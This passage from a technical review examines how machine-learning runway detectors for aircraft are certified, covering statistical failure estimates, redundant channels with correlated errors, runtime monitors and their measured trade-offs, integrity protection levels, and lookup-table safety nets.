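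$$\hat P=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

The detector failed in 571 of 999 simulated images, but the search oversamples failures. After weighting to correct for this, the estimated failure probability was $5.8\times10^{-3}$, or 0.58%. The estimate settled after just over 400 images. Ordinary random sampling would have found about six failures in 999 images, which would leave the true probability between about 0.2% and 1.3%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the estimate would take about 17,000 random images.

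Moss and colleagues also tried the method on three artificial problems with known answers. On two of them, 999 points chosen by the method gave an error below 1%. Grids, random points and other schemes that ignore earlier results had errors of 17 to 58%. In a smaller test with two separate failure regions, using all three of the method's rules gave an error of 4%, compared with 94% when it only refined the boundary.

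The saving means giving up a firm guarantee. The zero-failure formula gives a confidence limit that holds wherever the failures lie, whereas the surrogate's estimate could be too low if the search misses a small pocket of failures. Moss and colleagues provide a confidence interval for systems that behave randomly, but not for a deterministic detector. When simulated images are easy to generate, a developer could use the search to find weaknesses and then run a large random test to confirm the failure rate.

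The method also becomes harder to use with more parameters. A grid with 500 values for each of six parameters would have about $1.6\times10^{16}$ points, and the surrogate would need many more simulated images. Lacasa and colleagues note that, in general, the data needed to cover an input space grow exponentially with its dimensions. Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll angle, time of day, weather and other runways, and point to different sampling methods for handling the extra parameters.

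### The Xwing framework

Durand and colleagues built a certification argument for Xwing's runway detector around this search. A separate certification team keeps the test images away from the developers. After training, the team runs the search on the version of the model that will fly and compares the estimated failure probability with the limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach. If the detector fails, the team may describe the general kind of failure to the developers but may not give them the images for retraining.

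The test set contains only real images, and no landing sequence has images in both the training and test sets. It has 3,488 images, but they come from only nine flights. If the correlation between images from the same flight were 0.1, they would count as about 88 independent images, and if it were 0.5, as about 18. Even with no misses, 18 independent images could show only that the miss probability is below about 15%.

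The developers trained the detector on images of all 65 airports that the company's cargo airline served, and some others. Durand and colleagues call this "healthy" overfitting. It is sensible for an aircraft that flies only to known airports, but it makes the test results weak evidence of how the detector would perform at a new one.

The evidence for a limit as low as $10^{-4}$ therefore has to come mainly from the simulator, and it depends heavily on the assumed distributions. Moss and colleagues gave the glide angle a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, while Durand and colleagues used 0.3. An approach steeper than 4.5 degrees occurs about once in 740 approaches under the first assumption and once in 3.5 million under the second. If the detector failed on all of these steep approaches and no others, its failure rate would be more than ten times the limit under the first assumption and far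 below it under the second. Checking the assumptions against recorded flights, as Moss and colleagues recommend, could show which is more accurate.

Both papers report a failure probability of $5.8\times10^{-3}$ despite this difference, and even though Durand and colleagues stopped after 33 rounds and the other study after 333. Two independent measurements would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so the figure is better treated as one illustration of the method.

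Both groups propose flight tests to check the simulator at selected points. Suppose the aircraft flies 100 randomly chosen approaches and the detector behaves as the simulator predicted on every one. By the zero-failure formula, the applicant can say with 95% confidence that the simulator and the real detector disagree on fewer than 3% of approaches. But 3% is 300 times the failure limit, so the real detector could still fail far too often. The flight tests would reveal a badly wrong simulator, but they couldn't confirm its estimate of a very rare failure.

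Supporting $10^{-4}$ directly would take about 30,000 real approaches without a failure. When Durand and colleagues wrote their paper, Xwing's airline operated more than 400 flights a week with 35 small cargo aircraft. With a camera on each aircraft and one approach per flight, it could have recorded 30,000 approaches in about 17 months while its pilots landed as usual.

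## Redundancy, runtime monitors and the burden on the detector

An applicant needs tens of thousands of real approaches to support a failure limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach for a single detector. Designers can relax the limit on the detector by adding cameras and networks, or a monitor that rejects doubtful outputs, but only if the applicant shows that the added parts don't fail at the same time as the detector.

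### What the later stages can absorb

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, derive a requirement for one module from a limit on the whole system. One of their cases is a Boeing system that looks for vehicles on the runway before landing. A detector passes boxes to a tracker, which decides over many images whether an object is really there. If $l$ describes the detector's behaviour (for example, right or wrong) and $z$ the surroundings, the system meets a limit $\alpha$ when

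$$\sum_z\sum_l P(\text{failure}\mid l,z)\,P(l\mid z)\,P(z)<\alpha$$

The first factor depends on the tracker and the second on the detector. Suppose the limit on system failures is 1%, the surroundings don't vary, and the system fails 0.1% of the time when the detector is right. If the tracker turns 20% of the detector's errors into system failures, the detector can be wrong up to 4.5% of the time. If the tracker turns only 5% of them into failures, the detector can be wrong up to 18% of the time. A developer who changes the tracker therefore has to recalculate the detector's limit.

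### Three channels and a majority vote

Suppose an aircraft has three channels, each with its own camera, detector and twelve-image confirmation rule, and the system accepts a runway if at least two channels confirm it. If each channel fails to confirm the runway with probability $q$ and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability

$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3$$

$q$ can be as high as 0.82% and still meet Pai's objective of $2\times10^{-4}$ per encounter. By the binomial sum, each detector can then miss up to 22.7% of images, compared with 12.4% for a detector working alone.

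Fog can hide the runway from all three cameras at once. In the table, each channel still fails in 0.82% of encounters, but some of those failures happen in fog that affects every channel:

| Encounters in which fog blinds all three | System failure probability | Multiple of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3.0\times10^{-4}$ | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.2\times10^{-3}$ | 5.8 |
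| All of each channel's failures | $8.2\times10^{-3}$ | 41 |

In the last row, three channels are no better than one. Testing each channel separately would give 0.82% in every row, so the developer has to run all three on the same approaches and count how often they fail together.

The voting rule also affects false detections. Suppose each channel wrongly confirms a particular taxiway as the runway in 0.1% of encounters. With independent errors, the results are:

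| Channels that must confirm | Runway not confirmed | Taxiway confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | $5.5\times10^{-7}$ | $3.0\times10^{-3}$ |
| 2 of 3 | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | $3.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| 3 of 3 | $2.4\times10^{-2}$ | $1.0\times10^{-9}$ |

The last column is probably the most optimistic, because a taxiway that looks like a runway from one camera will usually look like one from the other two.

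### Errors that networks share

Two identical networks give the same output for the same image, so comparing them reveals only random hardware errors, such as a particle flipping a bit in memory (*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, 2020). To catch systematic errors, the networks have to differ. Separate cameras help even with identical networks, since dirt on one lens affects only one channel, but they don't help with a gap in the training data, which affects every channel.

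How different can two networks be? Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained image classifiers on handwritten characters and small photographs, varying the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even the most diverse networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.6. If two channels each fail with probability $q$ and their failures have correlation $\rho$, both fail with probability

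$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q)$$

For $q=0.82\%$ and $\rho=0.6$, the probability that a given pair of detectors fails together is 0.5%. A majority vote of three fails whenever those two do, so the system would exceed the objective by a factor of at least 25. The correlation of 0.6 comes from simple classification tasks and isn't an estimate for runway detectors, but it shows that separate training alone doesn't justify assuming independence.

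Gottschalk and colleagues could reduce the average correlation to zero by penalising shared errors during training, but this made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently. Even so, the combined performance fell short of what independent networks would achieve. For a landing system, these results favour pairing the camera with equipment that fog doesn't affect over adding a second camera.

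Independence would also save a great deal of testing. Suppose a system fails only if both of its channels fail, and the limit is $10^{-5}$ per approach. If the channels fail independently, each may fail in 0.32% of approaches, and showing this takes about 1,170 approaches per channel with no failures. Testing the whole system directly would take 300,000. But a correlation of only 0.0032 between the channels' failures doubles the probability that both fail. Ruling out a correlation that small by counting joint failures takes about as many approaches as testing the whole system, so most of the saving depends on assuming independence, which the per-channel tests are too short to check.

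### A hypothetical level A system

The runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues study for the FAA has three channels, with cameras on the nose and both wings. In each channel, an input filter blocks images unlike the training data, and the neural network estimates position and heading from the rest. The flight management system compares the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

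The hazard assessment lists failures at three levels:

| Level | Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
| Alignment system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
| Perception | No correction data from any channel | The flight management system can't work out the alignment |
| Perception | Hazardously misleading correction data | The aircraft may follow the wrong path |
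| Network | Robustness failure, for example under noise or tilt absent from the training data | The network gives a wrong position or heading |
| Network | Out-of-distribution input, for example after a sensor update | The filter blocks the image and the network gives no output |

Paul and colleagues rate the four failures above the network level as catastrophic and assume level A for the system, whether or not a pilot can override it. They also count an ordinary wrong answer on an unfamiliar but valid image as a failure condition if it can contribute to one of those four. A single channel cannot recognise such an error, so they added two more. They present redundancy as one simple example of a remedy.

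Two of their requirements deal with these failures. The training data must include every known non-adversarial variation that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions, and the flight management system must announce a failure when all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The second requirement doesn't define how far apart two results must be to count as disagreeing, or how long a cycle lasts. At ten cycles a second, an aircraft moving at 60 metres per second with its heading 2 degrees off the centreline drifts about 2 metres sideways before the announcement. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator recorded the training images, it drifts 21 metres, almost to the edge of a runway 45 metres wide. The rule also gives no warning if two channels report the same wrong position.

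If the objective for catastrophic failures is the usual $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, with one landing per hour, each of three independent channels may fail in at most 1.8 landings in 100,000. A condition that makes all three fail together may occur in at most one landing in a billion. Darkness affects all three cameras at once, and the network in the study was much less accurate at night. The requirements also don't call for the channels to use different networks. The published images come only from the right wing, so the nose and left-wing cameras would need their own training data, which might make the channels' errors somewhat less alike.

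### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Paul and colleagues argue for the network's safety using the Overarching Properties, three general properties that a product must have to be approved. A working group developed them between 2015 and 2019, and NASA published the defining document. The FAA and NASA are considering them as another way to approve software that existing standards don't suit.

- **Intent:** the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
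- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Daw and Holloway stress that the one-word labels have no meaning of their own, so an applicant must base the argument on the full statements and their definitions.

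The FAA's *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023) set out a first version of the argument for neural networks. In the 2026 version, intent covers the training data as well as the written requirements, because a network learns its detailed behaviour from data. Correctness covers training and verification, and the team that verifies the network must use data the developers never saw. Accuracy, stability and robustness fall under correctness because they are part of the requirements.

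Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show, because nobody can identify which parts of a network the requirements don't need. Paul and colleagues instead ask the applicant to list every potential failure condition of the network and mitigate each one, either in the network's own requirements or further downstream. If the list is complete and every mitigation works, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable effect. They concede that proving the list complete is hard.

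The argument gives the applicant a clear order of work and shows why the alarm in the flight management system belongs in the case for the network, but it doesn't set acceptable levels. Paul and colleagues leave questions open, including how to quantify a network's failure probability and how to define an abnormal image for the input filter. An applicant at level A would need answers to both.

### Three kinds of monitor

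Filters of this kind exist for runway detectors, and Dario and colleagues measured how well three of them work. They placed the monitors in series around the YOLOv5-nano detector described earlier:

- The ODD monitor uses position and attitude data to check that the aircraft is within the allowed approach cone, which extends 3 nautical miles from the runway. It has no data on weather.
- The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images.
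- The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs of error inside the detector. It records the values in the detector's last internal layer for correct detections in training, groups them, and puts limits around each group. It rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the groups.

They used three measures, all as shares of the whole test set. Safety gain is the share of images that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the detector gets right and the monitor rejects. The last column of the table follows from the other three, and the test set is the 2,212 synthetic LARD images:

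| Monitors | Safety gain (%) | Residual hazard (%) | Availability cost (%) | Errors among accepted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors removed almost half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types complement each other. But the monitors rejected 41% of all images, and the detector was still wrong on 17.7% of those that remained. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have lowered the residual hazard to 12.0%, not much worse than the 10.5% achieved with the monitors. This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which should reject images outside the ODD even when the detector is right. The OMS monitor had the highest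 precision, with errors in 38% of the images it rejected.

The loss of availability is larger over a whole encounter. With all three monitors, only 48.7% of images produce a correct, usable output. If the images were independent, the rule requiring six detections in twelve images would fail to confirm the runway in 42% of encounters, compared with about 0.4% without monitors. Dario and colleagues say availability remains insufficient for safety-critical systems.

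In a second experiment, they distorted the same images. These are some of the results for the OOD monitor, again in per cent of all images:

| Distortion | Severity (1 to 3) | Detector wrong | Wrong and rejected | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1 | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 |
| Fog | 3 | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 |
| Noise | 1 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 |
| Frosted blur | 2 | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 |

In the thickest fog, the detector was right on 71% of the images, but the monitor rejected nearly every image. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such images should be rare and their ODD excludes fog. If an ODD included light fog, the same monitor would often withdraw correct guidance. With frosted blur, the monitor was too permissive and let through about 85% of the errors.

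### Acceptable levels for a monitor

Let $e$ be the detector's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that the monitor catches, and $r$ the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Then

$$\text{undetected errors}=e(1-c),\qquad \text{withheld outputs}=e\,c+(1-e)\,r$$

A monitor that catches 90% of errors lets the detector make ten times as many without increasing the number that go undetected. The three monitors above catch 48%, which would allow almost twice as many. Catching an error is valuable because it changes the failure condition. In Balduzzi and colleagues' ratings for advice to a pilot, wrong guidance is a major failure without an alert but a minor one with it.

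An applicant who relies on a monitor therefore has to set a minimum for $c$ and a maximum for $r$ before testing. Like the miss limit, the minimum has to hold in each difficult condition. Under frosted blur at severity 2, the OOD monitor's $c$ was only 16%. A monitor can't find a runway that the detector missed, and each correct output it rejects adds a miss, so adding a monitor usually makes the miss limit stricter.

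Satellite navigation offers a model for setting these levels. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, adapt its integrity checks to a system that calculates position from runway corners. The designer sets an alert limit $\ell$, the largest tolerable position error, and an integrity risk, the highest acceptable value of

$$P\big(|\hat x-x^*|>\ell\ \text{ and }\ \lVert r\rVert<\tau\big)$$

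Here $\hat x$ is the computed position and $x^*$ the true one. The residual $r$ is the difference between the observed corner positions and those predicted from $\hat x$, scaled by their expected errors. If $\lVert r\rVert$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the system rejects the measurement. Otherwise it calculates a protection level, which is a bound on the position error that allows for faults the test missed. If this bound exceeds the alert limit, the system is marked unavailable.

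Four corners leave two equations to spare, and for ordinary Gaussian errors the false alarm probability is then $e^{-\tau^2/2}$. The table shows how often the test would overlook a fault that shifts the residual by five standard deviations:

| False alarms | Threshold $\tau$ | Faults overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 images | 3.0 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 images | 3.7 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 images | 4.8 | 38% |

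At 20 images a second, one false alarm in 1,000 images means one every 50 seconds. A developer who finds that rate unacceptable has to accept more missed faults or use more points on the runway.

Valentin and colleagues tried the residual test on their corner network. On ordinary validation images, the residuals closely followed the theoretical distribution. The researchers then moved the predicted far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, and the test could separate these cases from the ordinary ones.

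Some faults, such as locking on to a parallel runway of the same size, leave no residual. Bruvik and colleagues note that without assumptions about which faults can occur, the protection level would be infinite. The designer must therefore list the faults, give each a probability, and reserve part of the integrity risk for combinations that the system doesn't check. Those probabilities have to come from measuring the detector, so the monitor reduces the need for measurements but doesn't remove it.

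NASA's experiments with a centreline tracker show how a developer can derive a monitor's limits from tests. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes simulations of an unpiloted aircraft taxiing along a runway, with a failure limit of 40 feet (12 metres) from the centreline. The network was trained on images taken at 9 a.m., and its success rate fell after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow appeared on the runway. The monitor allows operation from 9 a.m. to 2:30 p.m., which includes half an hour of poorer performance.

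Their system also has a second network, which performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt on the lens. The monitor switches to it when dirt appears in places that disturb the first network, and to a conventional fallback if neither network is good enough. Switching uses the differences between networks more selectively than voting, but it works only for conditions that the developer has tested and the monitor can recognise.

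### Checking every input

The most complete protection would be to know in advance every input on which the network fails. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) achieve this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. A large table already gives the correct advice for each situation. They train small networks to reproduce the table, check the networks at every entry, and store the entries the networks get wrong in a smaller table. In use, the system looks in the smaller table first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there.

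| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Combined size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The original tables would need at least 4 GiB. A weak network makes the stored table larger but doesn't make the system less correct, so acceptance doesn't require a limit on the network's error rate. Christensen and colleagues argue that the generalisation gap is zero by construction, which would meet LM-04 without a statistical bound.

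The guarantee covers only the listed inputs, and the system rounds every real situation to the nearest one. The horizontal system has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so the system treats a bearing of 4 degrees as 0. Christensen and colleagues leave guarantees for the values in between to future work.

The method is impractical for camera images for two reasons. First, there are too many possible images. Even the 8 by 16 pixel images in Paul and colleagues' study could take about $10^{308}$ forms at 256 grey levels per pixel. Second, no table gives the right answer for every possible image. A developer could list combinations of distance, angle and light instead, but each combination covers countless images with different clouds, shadows and sensor noise, and the detector may find the runway in one and miss it in another. Safety Nets are therefore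 better suited to later functions that have few inputs and a known correct output for each.
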